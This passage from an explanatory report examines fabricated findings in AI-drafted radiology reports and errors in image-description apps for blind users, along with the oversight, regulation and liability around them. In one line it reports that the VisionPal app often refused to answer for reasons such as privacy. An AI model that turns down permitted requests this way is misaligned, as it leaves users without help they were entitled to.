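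Reviewing a sample of the agreeing reports can fill this gap if the sample is large enough. When radiologists catch 80% of the fabrications, 200 of the 8,200 agreeing reports contain one. A random sample of 200 agreeing reports would include about five of these, but chance could easily make it anywhere from one to nine, so the practice could estimate a total anywhere from 41 to 369. A sample of 2,000 would usually give an estimate between about 150 and 250, but would take radiologists ten times as long to review.

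The reviewers would also need to interpret the images before seeing the draft or the signed report, or they might accept the same false sentence. The evidence for Mosaic's method so far is Kottler's description, not a test of how many accepted errors it finds.

ACR suggests that practices can also track how often each radiologist overrides the AI. A low rate could mean that the AI is usually right or that the radiologist isn't checking it. ACR says its Assess-AI registry helps practices monitor and improve AI performance. According to an article in the ACR Bulletin, work to extend the registry to drafting models is still under way.

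### Professional guidance on generative AI

The ACR practice parameter recommends additional oversight for AI that the FDA does not regulate, including generative models and software hospitals build for themselves. This may mean a review by the hospital's research ethics board, extra legal review or more resources for monitoring. For models that interpret a whole image rather than perform one task, it warns of unpredictable performance, limited clinical testing and unclear malpractice liability.

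The Bulletin article says that a growing number of practices are using drafting models overseen by an ethics board, and acknowledges that these practices are moving ahead of existing regulation. It also says that many radiologists will have to learn to proofread AI drafts efficiently, and that at best this is like working with a senior trainee.

None of this guidance is binding. ACR describes its practice parameter as educational and says that nobody should use it to establish a legal standard of care. An accreditation programme may give the recommendations more force. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that ACR will start with 10 pilot sites in early 2027 and assess how they choose, test, monitor and govern AI, including some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device. The programme has no results yet. Even a hospital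 that follows every recommended procedure may not learn how many false findings its radiologists sign.

The multi-society statement similarly recommends testing AI on the population that will use it and monitoring its accuracy afterwards. It was published in January 2024, before drafting had spread widely, and most of its advice is about AI in general. Brady and colleagues warn that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or there are too few of them to supervise the AI. Understaffed departments also have the most to gain from faster reporting, so hospitals that are least able to check drafts may be the most eager to use them.

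### Rules in the United States and the European Union

The FDA has not issued guidance specific to generative AI in medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and is not meant to change policy. The law firm Covington wrote in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take several months or years.

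Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the FDA is considering two scales for judging risk. One measures how much the software does, from providing information to acting autonomously. The other measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A draft report would probably rank fairly low on the first scale, because a radiologist must sign it, but high on the second if a false finding could lead to a chest tube. Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. It also leaves open which kinds of generative software count as medical devices.

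Under the FDA's proposals, companies would test a product on standard sets of cases and then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software runs on real patients' data but doctors don't see its output. Northwestern tested its pneumothorax alerts in much this way. Testing draft reports this way would show the model's errors, but not how many of them radiologists would accept.

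The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This would be a bad trade if the monitoring only compared drafts with signed reports, because of the blind spot described above. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited the limitations of such monitoring when it rejected Harrison.ai's request in April.

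The April letter contains some of the best evidence that review before sale is useful. In one category of detection or diagnosis software, the FDA put every application on hold before eventually clearing it. According to Carey, the reasons for each hold included problems with the performance tests or their results, although many of the companies already had authorization for a similar product. This evidence doesn't show how many errors the reviews prevented in hospitals.

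Companies that sell diagnostic software in the European Union must comply with the Medical Device Regulation. The EU's AI Act also classes most AI in medical devices as high-risk and requires human oversight of it (Elnaeem, 2026, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*). These requirements were not due to apply to medical devices before August 2027.

The Act names automation bias and requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since AI errors misled even the trained physicians in the trial that Sánchez describes.

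### Who answers for a signed false finding?

The radiologist who signs a report is usually accountable for false findings in it, often together with the hospital or practice. According to ACR's practice parameter, practices and their physicians "ultimately bear responsibility and liability" for the care they provide. Elnaeem found no framework that transfers any of this accountability to software. The rules on who may sign a report differ between countries. In Britain, suitably qualified sonographers can issue their own ultrasound reports and are directly responsible for them.

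Brady and colleagues write that when care falls below an acceptable standard, the AI's developer and the hospital that introduced it may be liable, as well as the clinician.

A revised EU Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, should make claims against developers easier. It treats software as a product, so a patient injured by defective software that went on sale after that date can seek compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The patient must still show that the software was defective and caused the injury, which could be difficult if the hospital kept only the signed report.

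### Warnings and human help in description apps

App makers warn blind users about certain risks rather than having someone approve each description before the user hears it. According to OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, Be My Eyes told users not to rely on Be My AI to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street. Be My Eyes also told them that AI should never replace a white cane or a trained guide dog.

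The makers of the JAWS screen reader give more practical advice. Jones suggests comparing a description with what the user already knows. In one example, an AI described the crowd in a concert photograph as singing along, but Jones knew that the band was playing an instrumental. Picture Smart AI offers descriptions from two services, and Jones recommends treating large differences between them as a sign of error. The experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this advice. When accuracy is critical, the makers advise asking someone who can see both the image and the description.

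There is little evidence that general warnings change what people do. At least one participant in the VisionPal study used the app on a medicine label despite such a warning. More people might have done so without the warning, so this doesn't prove that warnings are useless. A fair test would compare users who hear a warning with users who don't.

Be My Eyes lets users leave the AI conversation and call a sighted volunteer, and Aira connects its users with trained agents. But users must first decide to call, and a wrong answer that sounds confident gives them little reason to. No study appears to have measured how often people ask for human help after an AI description, or how many errors that help corrects.

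**Photo advice.** Microsoft's Seeing AI gives spoken directions to help users fit a whole page into the frame. Better photos should reduce errors, but the advice has to address what is wrong with the photo. Participants in a study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found Be My AI's advice too general.

**Abstention.** An app can decline to answer when the photograph doesn't contain the information. Refusals protect users from false claims only if they happen when the model is likely to be wrong, but VisionPal often refused for other reasons, such as privacy.

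*Beyond Alt Text* (2025), an essay published by the American Foundation for the Blind, calls on platforms to add further safeguards by labeling AI-written descriptions and letting users report errors. It also recommends that blind and low-vision people take part in training and evaluating the tools. Error reports have a similar weakness to Mosaic's automated comparison, because users can't report errors they haven't noticed. App makers could reduce this problem by asking sighted reviewers to check a random sample of descriptions against the photographs, with the users' permission.

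### Duties of an app that is not a medical device

Companies generally sell description apps as consumer software, not medical devices, so they don't normally have to show a medical regulator how often the apps are wrong, even if people use them to read medicine labels.

Consumer protection law still applies, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make deceptive claims. In 2025 it required accessiBe, which sells AI software for making websites accessible to disabled people, to pay $1 million over misleading claims about what the product could do. A company that promised its description app would read every label correctly could face similar action, but one that makes no such promise can still sell an inaccurate app.

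The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Users of Be My AI already know they are using AI, so the rule does little to help them recognise a false description. The EU's new product liability rules may matter more, because a user who took too much medicine after an app misread the dose could argue that the app was defective. A warning not to use the app for medicines might help the company's defence, but courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product.

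According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the FDA's discussion paper recognises that AI functions for patients may need stronger controls than those for clinicians, because a lack of expertise makes errors harder to notice. The same argument applies to a blind person who can't check a label. But the paper concerns medical devices, so most description apps would probably fall outside it even if the FDA turned it into policy.

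### Do the benefits outweigh the errors?

Supporters of draft reporting argue that hospitals need help. The Bulletin article says that demand for imaging is growing much faster than radiologists' capacity, and that the profession can't close the gap by working as it does now. A late report can also harm a patient. There is fairly good evidence that drafts save time on average. The evidence that they reduce total errors is weaker, and mostly doesn't separate fabrications from omissions.

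Critics argue that human review can shift responsibility. When ACR asked its members about Harrison.ai's petition, radiologists worried that responsibility for safety would move from regulators and manufacturers to the hospitals and doctors using the software, with no payment for the extra work. They were concerned about detection and diagnosis software, but the concern applies at least as strongly to draft reports, which contain more statements to check. Experiments show that wrong AI advice can mislead experienced radiologists, but not that patients do worse overall when radiologists use drafts.

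Both sides could be right. Suppose that for every 1,000 reports, drafts prevent 30 missed findings and add 10 false ones. Total errors fall by 20, which supports using the drafts. But up to ten patients may have unnecessary tests or treatment, and the radiologists who signed their reports may be held responsible. A hospital that measures only total errors could not distinguish this system from a better one that prevents 20 missed findings and adds no false ones.

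The dispute over description apps is similar, but there is less evidence on either side. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) accepts that conversational tools can give blind people more independence, and that even a vague description of an online image may be better than none. It objects to what it calls "automated inclusion", in which companies use AI to appear accessible while neglecting human-written descriptions and ways to correct mistakes. The risk is plausible, but AFB's essay doesn't measure how often this happens.

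Wider access is a good defence of an app's errors when the user would otherwise have no description at all, but a much weaker one when they could phone a pharmacist or a sighted volunteer.
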